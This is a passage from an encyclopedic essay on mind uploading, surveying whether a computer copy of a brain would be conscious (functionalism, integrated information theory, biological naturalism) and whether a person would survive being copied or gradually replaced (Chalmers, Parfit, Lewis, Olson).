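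One reason Chalmers resists this is that fading and dancing qualia are strange but involve no contradiction. The argument is about what can happen under the laws of the actual world and leaves open that Robot might have had no experience under other laws.

The other reason would hold even if fading and dancing qualia were contradictory. The argument's conclusion is that if one of two systems is conscious, so is the other. It starts from the fact that human brains produce experience, without explaining that fact. Chalmers thinks that even a complete knowledge of neurons would leave unexplained why it feels like something to see red, and the feeling would be equally unexplained in silicon. He summarizes this as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out". Someone who thinks that knowledge of neurons would explain the feeling can say the same about chips.

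In the 2010 article, Chalmers agrees with the common complaint that nobody has any idea how a computer could be conscious, but he points out that nobody has any idea how a lump of neural tissue could be either. He says the gap is "just as wide in both cases". Unless someone can identify a difference in principle between neurons and chips that matters to experience, he thinks we should assume by default that both can support it.

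## Theories on which a computer copy of a brain would not be conscious

Several philosophers and neuroscientists believe a computer copy of a brain would not be conscious, but they disagree about why. Some think experience depends on living tissue, or on physical features of brain activity that chips would lack. Integrated information theory allows that silicon hardware could be conscious, but implies that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. So a person whose neurons were replaced with chips might be conscious according to one of these theories but not another.

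### Doubts about functional duplicates

Block's doubt is the most modest. He imagines a "superficial functional isomorph" of a human being, a creature whose mental states relate to one another, and to what it perceives and does, in all the ways that everyday psychology describes. It winces when something hurts it and looks for water when it is thirsty, but its insides may work quite differently from ours. Schneider and Mandik explain in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future* that Block claims only that we cannot tell whether such a creature would feel anything, because for all we know consciousness depends on the underlying material.

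A functional isomorph in Chalmers' sense would be a much closer copy, since it matches the brain neuron by neuron. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that the idea of a perfect copy makes sense. Timing matters a great deal in a brain, and a chip might take a millisecond, or a tenth of a millisecond, longer than the neuron it replaced. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the copy is still perfect, because systems are only ever functionally similar to some degree. He thinks substrate independence, the idea that a mind could run on different materials, also comes in degrees, and that there is not much of it.

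His own guess about the basis of experience draws on Bruno van Swinderen's work on fly brains. Neurons send each other spikes, which are brief, separate signals. Brains also have large-scale electrical oscillations, which an EEG can detect. These arise as ions move rhythmically across cell membranes, too weakly to set off a spike. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the oscillations. A neuron may take part in the activity of one group of cells if it fires at one moment, and of another group if it fires slightly later. If experience depends on both spikes and oscillations, a machine that copied only the signals between neurons would leave out the oscillations.

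Godfrey-Smith argues that simulating the oscillations as well would not be enough, because a simulation can represent a process without containing it. A computer could track the oscillations by rapidly writing numbers to memory addresses that stand for points in the brain, but nothing in the machine would oscillate in the way the brain does. He thinks experience needs a real version of the process, perhaps in another material, with the right relations between its parts.

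Godfrey-Smith also denies that a person's behavior would stay exactly the same as chips replaced neurons. At first a hand might move a millimeter differently, and the differences would grow as the surgeon replaced more neurons. This is a fair objection to Chalmers' argument as he states it, but a functionalist doesn't need behavior to stay exactly the same. Ordinary brains vary slightly from one moment to the next, and nobody thinks this threatens their experience. A patient whose hand moved a millimeter differently, and who had lost all experience of color but still described colors correctly, would be nearly as puzzling as Chalmers' Joe. Godfrey-Smith's objection therefore works only if the differences become large. That depends on how much of the brain's physical activity chips could reproduce, which nobody knows yet.

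### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes one of the most detailed recent cases for a biological view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. In the standard sense of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. Brains may do things that are not computations in this sense. Electromagnetic fields change continuously, for example, and metabolism requires particular materials.

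Seth agrees with Block that the neuron replacement story begs the question, and adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

He then gives evidence that what a neuron does is hard to separate from what it is. One example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain but spreads freely through cell membranes instead of crossing from one cell to the next at a synapse. A silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Another example is that some spikes protect the neuron itself from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to clear, so a chip that copied these spikes would have no need for them itself.

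Cao attributes this to evolution, which builds new functions on top of old ones without keeping them separate from the material. Seth mentions that something similar can happen in silicon. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits relied on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

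Seth also uses the idea of "mortal computation", which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal because the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine and can outlast the machines it runs on. This requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth thinks brains use too little energy to work this way, and that any computations they perform must therefore be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. Wang applies the idea to uploading in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* and concludes that copying a brain's structure could not transfer its consciousness to a new system.

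This argument is a good reason to think that brains are unlike digital computers, but a weaker reason to think that a digital computer could not be conscious, since a wasteful machine might still go through states that correspond to the brain's. Seth answers that the machine would be performing a different computation and that nobody could guarantee an exact match. A functionalist will ask why an inexact match would remove experience altogether.

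Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Nonliving devices can have electromagnetic fields and precise timing, and some experimental chips already communicate in spikes or use continuous signals. These properties may therefore count against running a mind as software on an ordinary computer without counting against artificial brains in general. Seth partly accepts this. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present course but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he presents his objections to neuron replacement as reasons for doubt, not as a disproof.

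Researchers have developed measures of whether a system's large-scale behavior depends on its fine detail, which Seth mentions as a way to get evidence. A programmer can ignore the electronics of a working computer because the software's next state follows from its present state. If brain activity at the level of neurons were similarly self-contained, chips could reproduce it without copying the chemistry underneath. Such a finding would show that functional isomorphs are more feasible than Seth expects, but not that they feel anything.

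### Whether simulating a process reproduces it

In *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis*, a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2014) warns against confusing a process with a simulation of it. A computer model of photosynthesis may match every step of the real process, but it will not produce sugar.

The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) answers that the product of a mind is bodily movement. Engineers could connect a simulated mind to a robot body, which would then produce real movement. This shows that an upload could do much of the brain's work, but Pigliucci could accept that and still doubt that the upload feels anything. Neither the comparison with photosynthesis nor the one with a simulated rainstorm can settle whether consciousness is something a simulation reproduces.

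*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends functionalism. It accepts that the slogan "simulation is not instantiation" is true of some systems, such as a device that only plays back a recording of a brain's activity. But it argues that a running simulation of the brain is a physical system with causes and effects of its own. To deny that the simulation is conscious, a critic has to name the missing structure, whether biological, electromagnetic or of some other kind, and explain why consciousness requires it.

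Pigliucci suggests that a computer copy of a brain might lack the right chemistry. Neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, and he argues that they could not do these things if their chemistry were too different. He says that whether silicon neurons could work as well is an empirical question nobody has answered. John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks this is Pigliucci's strongest ground. An engineer who copied everything in the brain would be making another biological brain, and one who left things out would risk losing something essential. Doctors can check from outside that an artificial heart does everything a heart needs to do, but they have no such check for consciousness. These points give reason to doubt uploading, but they do not show that it must fail, because a conscious upload could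 be possible even if nobody knows how to build one.

Pigliucci gives two further arguments against the idea that the mind is a computation. One relies on Jerry Fodor, who helped to found the computational theory of mind but came to think that it covers only some mental processes. The other is that Turing's work did not show that a Turing machine can compute everything that any machine can. Danaher finds the first argument little more than an appeal to authority. He replies to the second that a defender of uploading need not assume that a mind could run on a classic digital computer, because some other mechanism might work. This is a reasonable defense of artificial minds, but it does not defend uploading to a digital computer, which is the kind of machine most people have in mind when they talk about uploading.

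### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness requires a structure that conventional computers lack. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties on which consciousness depends in IIT as neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory starts from axioms about experience, such as that each experience is a single whole, and infers what a physical system must be like to have experiences.

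According to integrated information theory, a conscious system must have causal power over itself as a whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, one works out how far the system's present state limits what its previous and next states could be, and then how much of this constraint would be lost if the system were cut in two so that one part no longer affected the other. Φ depends on the cut that loses the least constraint, and it is zero if some cut loses none.

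Suppose that two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If either stops affecting the other, the pair no longer works as it did, so it has some Φ. Now suppose that B copies A but does not affect it. Removing B's influence on A changes nothing, because there was none, so Φ is zero. Larger systems in which signals travel only forward also have zero Φ. According to IIT, only a "complex" is conscious, meaning a set of parts whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. The causal structure of the complex determines what the experience is like.

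Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2014) apply this to brain simulation in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. The computer is as real as a brain, but to find out whether it is conscious, one must examine how its transistors affect one another, not the neurons that its program describes. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes with low Φ, each lasting about as long as a tick of the computer's clock and none having anything like a human experience.

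*What we are is more than what we do* (2021), also by supporters of IIT, adds that this would hold whatever software the computer ran, but that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied IIT to pairs of small systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to IIT they did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did.

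Shanahan (2015) notes in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* that if IIT is true, functionalism about consciousness is false. A functionalist can reply that the computer does contain the brain's causal organization. When the program updates the number that stands for one neuron, this changes the numbers that stand for the neurons it connects to. Chalmers sees no reason why it should matter that a processor carries out the change. It matters a great deal under IIT, because only the physical influence of the machine's parts on one another counts.

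Functionalists can also question how anyone could find out that IIT is right. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system whose signals travel only forward can match any given pattern of inputs and outputs. IIT counts such systems as unconscious, so it implies that an unconscious system could do whatever a conscious one does, including say the same things about its experience. Supporters of IIT accept this because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does. But scientists test theories of consciousness largely by asking people what they experience, and no such test could tell the two systems apart. Anyone who accepts IIT's conclusion about computers must therefore trust its axioms, and the step from those axioms to Φ, well beyond the brains on which scientists can test the theory.

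### From chips in the brain to a program on a computer

Suppose a surgeon replaces all of a patient's neurons, one by one, with chips. Each chip sits where its neuron was, receives signals from the same neighbors and sends signals to the same neighbors. The patient now has a silicon brain and behaves as before.

Engineers then replace the chips, one at a time, with small radios linked to a conventional computer. Each radio sends incoming signals to the computer, where a program calculates how the chip would have responded, and the radio passes that response on. At the end, the computer's memory holds a set of numbers for every former neuron, and a few processors repeatedly fetch these numbers, update them and put them back. The patient still behaves as before.

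| Theory | Chips in place of neurons | Program on a conventional computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, if the chips physically affect one another as the neurons did | Almost no consciousness |
| Experience needs real large-scale oscillations | Conscious only if the chips produce them | Not conscious |
| Experience needs living tissue | Not conscious | Not conscious |

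The chips keep the brain's physical pattern of influence, with billions of parts acting on one another at once. In the computer, the memory cells that stand for two neighboring neurons have no direct effect on each other, and the wiring is the same whatever program the machine runs. A supporter of IIT can therefore hold that the chips would be conscious but the program would not. Even the chips might not be conscious if each one contained a tiny conventional processor, since such a processor could break up into smaller complexes, as the computer could. Godfrey-Smith could also distinguish the two cases, because chips might physically produce something like the brain's oscillations, while the program would only calculate them.

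Chalmers' nanotransfer covers both procedures, and his argument treats them alike, which is reasonable for a functionalist. He could repeat the argument for the move to the computer and say that if integrated information theory (IIT) were right, the patient would lose all experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. This will not persuade supporters of IIT, who already accept that what a system says about its experience can be false. On their view, a person who wanted to upload would need to ask how the machine was built, because a perfect copy of the brain's activity in software would not be enough for consciousness.

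### Brown's argument about simulated people

In the 2012 symposium, Richard Brown used simulated worlds to challenge Chalmers' zombie argument against materialism. A zombie in the strict sense is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Chalmers argues that if such zombies are possible, experience must be something over and above the physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires a full physical duplicate, because many materialists accept that a duplicate that merely behaves and functions like a person might lack qualia.

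As Chalmers restates it, Brown's argument starts from biological materialism, the view that consciousness is nothing more than a biological process. On this view, a perfect simulation of a conscious person would not be conscious. But if the simulation is part of a world that perfectly simulates our physics, Brown says, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original. They are therefore a zombie, and a materialist can accept that zombies are possible.

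Chalmers replies that a simulated person is only a functional duplicate of the original, not a physical one, because the simulated brain is made of silicon rather than neurons. To other people in the simulation, it would seem to have the same physical structure that real brains seem to us to have, but this does not make it the same kind of thing. He compares it to the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a liquid on another planet looks and behaves just like water but is a different substance. Biological materialists could already say that functional duplicates feel nothing.

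He adds that this makes the biological view similar to Russellian monism, the theory that consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of physical processes and not just on the structure that physics describes. On either view, two systems can perform exactly the same functions and still differ in experience because different physical processes carry out those functions.

Chalmers seems right that a simulation is not a physical duplicate, and this protects his argument against materialism. But for someone about to upload, a functional duplicate that feels nothing would be no better than a zombie in the strict sense.

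### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider thinks it is an open question whether silicon can support consciousness, and she has proposed a way to investigate it. Part of her doubt comes from chemistry. Carbon forms stronger, more stable bonds than silicon and far more compounds, which is why astrobiologists expect life elsewhere to be carbon-based. Schneider and Pete Mandik argue that if this difference matters to life, it might also matter to consciousness. This is a weak reason, since a computer chip does not need to form complex molecules, but they offer it only as grounds for keeping the question open. In *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a 2025 guest post, Schneider denies that language models such as ChatGPT are conscious but says that some other existing systems are serious contenders.

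The discovery of natural silicon-based life would help settle whether silicon can support consciousness, if the creatures talked about their experiences and could not have picked up the habit from biological beings. The chip test is more practical. Surgeons replace the parts of the brain that support consciousness with chips, one at a time, and the patient reports whether anything is missing. If a chip failed to support the experience that depended on the original part, Schneider and Mandik expect the patient to notice or to behave oddly, as people do after some brain injuries. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but years of failures would be evidence that silicon is unsuitable. If a patient had all these parts replaced and noticed no loss, that would be evidence that silicon can support consciousness.

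Schneider and Mandik know that Chalmers would expect no odd behavior, because each chip does exactly what the original part did. They reply that a chip that did not support consciousness would not be a true functional duplicate, since it would presumably signal to the rest of the brain that something was wrong. But they don't explain why it would send such a signal. A chip designed to send the same signals as the part it replaces will send them whether or not it supports experience.

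Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, raise what they call the audience problem, an objection Schwitzgebel later made to the fading qualia argument. They argue that anyone who distrusts the reports of a fully silicon brain should also distrust those of a patient whose brain is mostly silicon, and that anyone who trusts the fully silicon brain's reports does not need Schneider's test.

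Schneider grants that a manufacturer could build "sham" chips that falsely signaled consciousness, but she thinks this unlikely in an honest engineering project. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that even an honestly made chip could mislead, because it would return the usual signal when the patient introspected. The test would also remain open to doubt if real introspection cannot be wrong, as some philosophers hold, because a doubter could then question whether the patient was still introspecting.

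Udell and Schwitzgebel think that replacing a brain part by part could still help people who already accept a particular theory. It might confirm that the new system keeps the internal organization that a theory such as IIT requires, which an upload made in one step might lack. But the patient's reports alone could not confirm this. If engineers moved the work of chips that had passed the test to a conventional computer, the patient would go on giving the same reports, even though the experience would be lost according to IIT.

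## Why a copy beside the living original suggests that copying is death

Suppose that a computer running a good enough copy of someone's brain would be conscious. A person about to have their brain frozen, sliced and scanned would still want to know whether they will wake up in the computer or the procedure will kill them and create someone else. Chalmers calls the first view optimistic and the second pessimistic. His argument for pessimism starts with a scan that does no damage.

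### BioDave and DigiDave

In an example from Chalmers, a technician scans Dave's brain without harming it and uses the record to start a conscious upload. Chalmers calls the person with the old body BioDave and the person in the computer DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think of himself as Dave and of DigiDave as a copy. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. Chalmers suggests that this is simply because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not.

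Now suppose that the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. The technician would have collected the same information and started the same program. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. Chalmers sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
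3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

"Identical" here means numerically identical. After a destructive scan nobody else could be Dave, so the conclusion seems to imply that Dave is dead.

The point about possessions is weak support for the first premise. A court might let BioDave keep the house for practical reasons, such as preventing multiple claims on an estate, regardless of which one was really Dave. The stronger support is that BioDave has Dave's brain and has gone on living as if nothing had happened.

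### The teletransporter

Chalmers adapted the argument from discussions of teletransportation. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit describes a man who often travels this way, from a scanner on Earth to a machine on Mars that builds his replica. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records travelers without destroying them, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars.

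The new scanner has damaged his heart, and he will probably die within days. His replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book, but the man finds this only a little consoling. When he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, and it will outlive him by forty years. His earlier trips had seemed like a fast way to travel, but they now look like a series of deaths, because the machine on Mars built a replica every time.

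The replica corresponds to DigiDave and the man on Earth to BioDave. The main difference is that the replica has a biological brain and so keeps the traveler's physical organization, while an upload keeps only the functional organization. Chalmers thinks the two cases raise closely related questions once we grant that uploads are conscious. This seems right, because the replica's brain is just as new as the upload's computer, and anyone who thinks survival requires the same brain will say both procedures kill. The 2009 survey of philosophers covered only a machine that destroys the traveler, so it doesn't show how many of those who leaned toward survival would still do so after hearing about the new scanner.

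### Making survival depend on a rival

An optimist can reject the second premise by adopting a closest-continuer theory. This theory fits the common judgment that BioDave is Dave, because while BioDave is alive, he is the person most closely related to Dave. DigiDave is then someone else. But if the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest remaining candidate, and Dave survives as him. In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Nathaniel Brown (2024) defends this theory and concludes that people could survive both destructive and gradual uploading.

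The drawback is that Dave's survival depends on what happens to something else. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable, and a small change in timing shows why. Suppose the upload starts running at noon. On a simple version of the theory, Dave wakes up in the computer if the scanner destroys his brain one second before noon, but if it destroys his brain one second after noon, a new person wakes up there and Dave dies. Yet DigiDave has the same memories and experiences in either case. A defender could make an exception for brief overlaps, but would then have to say how long an overlap can last before destroying the brain kills Dave.

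Frozen brains raise a similar problem. Chalmers imagines technicians who make a series of uploads from a preserved brain and eventually revive the brain itself. A closest-continuer theorist has to decide whether an upload that had counted as the original person for years would stop being that person when the brain was revived.

Many philosophers prefer a stricter rule, that a person survives if their psychological continuity does not branch. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, tests this rule by supposing that technicians upload someone to two computers at once. The two uploads have equal claims to be the original person, but they cannot both be that person, because then they would be identical to each other. The rule therefore implies that neither is the original, although either would have been if the other had not existed. Olson asks how the second upload could destroy someone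 when it has no effect on the first. Logic rules out both uploads being the original, but he doesn't think logic alone can explain why a person stops existing. Schneider and Corabi also use duplicates, as part of a broader objection to the idea that a person could survive any upload.

Strictly applied, the rule also makes a harmless scan fatal, since BioDave and DigiDave are both psychologically continuous with Dave. Olson points out that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain now. If they were, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with his body would finish it without noticing anything. Defenders could amend the rule to favor whoever has the original body, but they would then need to explain why the body matters only when there are two candidates.

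### Fission

Another way out is to reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person. This is hard to accept, because they are two conscious beings who may be in different places, thinking different things.

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, does not find it absurd that one person could have two bodies and a divided mind. He thinks this description stops being useful once the two halves lead separate lives and might not recognize each other if they met. He also dislikes the suggestion that the two people together make up the original person. If they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting, one on each side and one on both.

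Parfit's own solution comes from cases of fission. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the fibers that connect the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere sees one half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, so psychologists can question the two separately. In Parfit's simplified version, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked to write the only color he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit concludes that a person can have two streams of consciousness at once and, in each, be unaware of what the other contains.

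The philosopher David Wiggins imagined a more drastic operation, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. It would be arbitrary to say that he survives as one and not the other, because the two halves are exactly alike. It is also hard to say that he dies, because people have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. If the second transplant also works, Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

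Parfit answers that survival should not be treated as identity. The man is not identical to either of the resulting people, but his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit calls this relation R and divides it into connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of such links. Relation R can hold between one person and two later people, which identity cannot do because it holds only between a thing and itself. Parfit compares a man who regards division as death to someone who learns that a drug would double his years of life and thinks that taking it would kill him. Division also gives the man extra years, except that they run concurrently.

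The argument affects what a patient should choose. Suppose a woman's body is failing, and transplanting either half of her brain has an independent 60 percent chance of success. If she wants there to be someone identical to her, and division would end her existence, she should let the surgeons try only one transplant, because trying both would lower the chance of exactly one success to 48 percent. But trying both raises the chance of at least one success to 84 percent, and most people would surely choose to try both.

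Chalmers suggests that an optimist could treat nondestructive uploading as fission. Dave would then be identical to neither BioDave nor DigiDave, but he would survive as both in the sense that matters. Even if destructive uploading does not preserve identity, as the argument concludes, it might still be as good as ordinary survival. Parfit similarly thinks that being destroyed and replicated by a teletransporter is about as good as surviving.

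Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. It neither makes Dave's prospects depend on a rival nor turns BioDave and DigiDave into one person. But if Dave survives equally as both, DigiDave seems to have as good a claim as BioDave to the house and the friends. Dave could decide who gets the house by signing a contract before the scan, but his friends would still have to work out whom they owed their loyalty. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues more broadly that the view of identity that makes uploading seem possible also undermines the usual reason for wanting it.

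The fission reply answers the pessimist's argument, but it gives no reason to think that Dave would survive a destructive scan. Parfit starts by assuming that a person would survive if only one hemisphere lived on. The matching assumption about uploading is that Dave would survive as DigiDave if BioDave did not exist, which the pessimist denies. Parfit (1993) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Brueckner, who argued that Parfit has to show that relation R is what matters rather than assume it. The two cases also differ because the half-brain patients have equal shares of the original brain, whereas BioDave has all of Dave's brain and DigiDave has none of it.

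Relation R may also hold where Parfit does not want it to. According to *Fission, sameness, and survival*, his own definition implies that the relation holds across branches as well as along them. The relation that is supposed to matter in survival would then hold between BioDave and DigiDave, which is very different from what people ordinarily mean by surviving.

### Two people all along

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit about relation R but wanted to keep the commonsense belief that identity matters. He treated a person as a series of short-lived stages linked by that relation. Two people can share stages, which Olson compares to two railway lines sharing a stretch of track. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave both existed long before the scan. They shared every stage of Dave's life until the technician started the upload, so one person never becomes two.

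Parfit objects that on Lewis's view the wrong person survives. Suppose BioDave dies an hour after the scan and DigiDave lives for fifty years. The stage before the scan is R-related to DigiDave's later life, so on Lewis's view BioDave, who shares that stage, has what matters. But BioDave wanted to live on himself, and only DigiDave does.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that BioDave could not have had that wish before the scan. The two men then shared one brain and one set of thoughts, so they could not have a thought about only one of them surviving. They could wish only that at least one of them would survive, or that both would. DigiDave clearly gets what he wanted even though they do not both survive, so the wish must have been for at least one to survive. BioDave had the same wish, so it came true for him too.

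Lewis tests this with "survival insurance" from a novel by Justin Leiber, which closely resembles scan-and-copy uploading. A company records a customer's mind from time to time. If the customer dies in an accident, the company plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks that anyone who would be fairly happy with this policy mainly wants at least one continuation. But his reply covers only what the customer wants before the recording. By the time of the accident, the customer has thoughts that nobody else shares, and can still wish that they themselves would live.

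Lewis's view also makes the number of people in a room today depend on what a technician does next year. Parfit compares it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Baber (2024) proposes a variant that avoids this result by identifying a person with a stage rather than the whole series. On this variant, one person exists before fission and two exist afterward, each of whom was that person, and the question of how many there were all along has no answer. A defender of uploading could use this to say that DigiDave was Dave, but the same reasoning applies to BioDave.

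### Branching identity

Defenders of branching identity go further than Parfit and hold that identity itself can continue in two people. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, compares the process to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells of equal standing and no original. He treats a person as a type, like a word, and brains and computers as tokens, like printed copies of that word. At first the scan gives Dave's type a second token. As their experiences diverge, the two tokens come to represent different types with an equal claim to descend from Dave. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the same distinction to allow for branching.

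Wiley mainly argues against the thought that after a harmless scan, you would find yourself still in your old body. He calls this circular, because "you" already refers to the person with the old body. The person in the computer would also remember lying down for the scan, and would say that it had worked. The experience of staying in one place doesn't show that you are the person in the old body either, because people can wake up in a different room from the one they fell asleep in, or seem to be somewhere else while wearing a virtual reality headset, without becoming anyone new.

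Wiley is right that BioDave's impression of having stayed put proves nothing by itself. But the two cases differ even when described without bias, because BioDave has the same living brain as Dave. The question is whether that difference matters.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares novels with paintings. A novel survives if someone scans it and destroys the manuscript, but a painting does not survive as a digital image. He argues that uploading can preserve people only if they are types, like novels, abstract things that can have many copies. Fission would then be no puzzle, since two copies can contain the same novel without being the same copy. Goldwater takes no stand on whether people are types.

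Olson thinks people are not patterns, because patterns do not change. When someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become round. A person does change, by waking up, falling asleep and having one thought after another, so a person could at most be an instance of a pattern. Every object is an instance of a pattern, including the brain that stays behind after the scan.

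It is also unclear what branching identity adds to Parfit's account. Parfit can already say, without revising the logic of identity, that Dave has everything that matters in both BioDave and DigiDave. Some defenders of branching identity recommend destructive scanning to people who want a longer life, because a harmless scan leaves behind a branch that will still grow old and die. That would be terrible advice if BioDave alone is Dave.

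### Olson's biological objection

Olson thinks puzzles about branching and copying come from a deeper problem. He imagines that two societies have obtained a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica about his philosophy, because questioning the man himself would be unkind. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both would have to run the same program on the same kind of computer, so if uploading could move a person, there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and copying him.

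Olson's explanation is that people are material things. A material thing can change all its parts over time, as a living body does, but it can't lose all its matter at once and continue in new matter elsewhere, which is why a shoe or a dog can't be sent by telegraph. Olson thinks we are biological organisms, and an organism stays where it is during a scan, whether or not the scan harms it. The same is true if we are brains, as a few philosophers believe. No computer could once have been an embryo or a brain, so on either view no computer could be the person who was scanned.

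A biological theorist can accept both of Chalmers' premises. On this view, BioDave is Dave because he is the same animal, or has the same brain, and DigiDave was never Dave. This explanation does not depend on BioDave and DigiDave competing to count as Dave, and it implies that a destructive scan is an ordinary death followed by the creation of someone new.

An optimist might fall back on Parfit's position and say that DigiDave has what matters even if he is not Dave. Olson answers by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain without damaging it, then torture either the upload or the person with his body, and that they let him choose which. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the upload. If uploading preserved what matters, he should not care which one they tortured.

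A follower of Parfit can reply that this preference is a habit, formed in a world where minds never leave their bodies, and Olson admits that he may be wrong about what is in his interest. The case still poses a serious difficulty for the fission reply, which treats BioDave and DigiDave as equals. Someone facing Wiggins' operation would have no selfish reason to spare one half-brain patient rather than the other, but most people facing a scan would probably choose as Olson does.

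Olson's own view also has a drawback. If a person is a whole organism, someone whose brain is moved into another body stays behind with an empty skull, but Parfit thinks most people would agree on reflection that the person goes with the brain. The view that we are brains avoids this result. Requiring material continuity also rules out less than the telegraph example suggests, because it allows a brain's matter to be replaced gradually, though not all at once.

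## From gradual replacement to survival

Copying a brain looks like death partly because the original person could still be alive beside the copy. Gradual replacement, at least as philosophers usually describe it, creates no second person, because chips replace the neurons inside Dave's head and no separate machine starts up with his memories. Chalmers bases his case for optimism on this procedure. He then argues that Dave could survive having his whole brain replaced at once. This conflicts with his argument from the harmless scan, so at least one of the two arguments must fail.

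### One percent a month

Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, replace another 1 percent a month later, and carry on for 100 months. After a little more than eight years, he has no neurons left. Chalmers assumes that the chips preserve consciousness and asks only whether the patient is still Dave. If Daveₙ is the person after n months, and Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, the argument runs:

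1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of numerical identity. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, and one can repeat this as often as necessary. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that Dave stops existing in some particular month, when a working substitute replaces 1 percent of his brain. Chalmers then divides that 1 percent into ever smaller pieces, as he does in his argument about consciousness. An opponent who still denies the premise has to say that replacing one neuron can kill someone. Neurons die in healthy people too, so any of us might already have died this way without anyone noticing.

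The argument has the same form as an old paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, which seems to imply that a single grain is a heap. That reasoning must go wrong somewhere, and the reasoning about Dave might go wrong in the same way. One could say that halfway through the operations there is no fact about whether the patient is Dave. Or one could stop talking about identity and say that survival comes in degrees, so that each Daveₙ survives to a large degree as the next one but to a smaller degree as later ones. If every operation preserved 99 percent of whatever matters, about 37 percent would remain after 100 operations, so on this view the surgeons would be killing Dave slowly.

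Chalmers finds survival by degrees counterintuitive, but his more important reply is that nothing shows Dave is slowly dying. Dave's memories and character are as strong as they would have been without the operations. Only the amount of original tissue decreases. If losing original tissue is enough to kill a person, then we may also be dying in ordinary life, because our brains replace their matter over the years.

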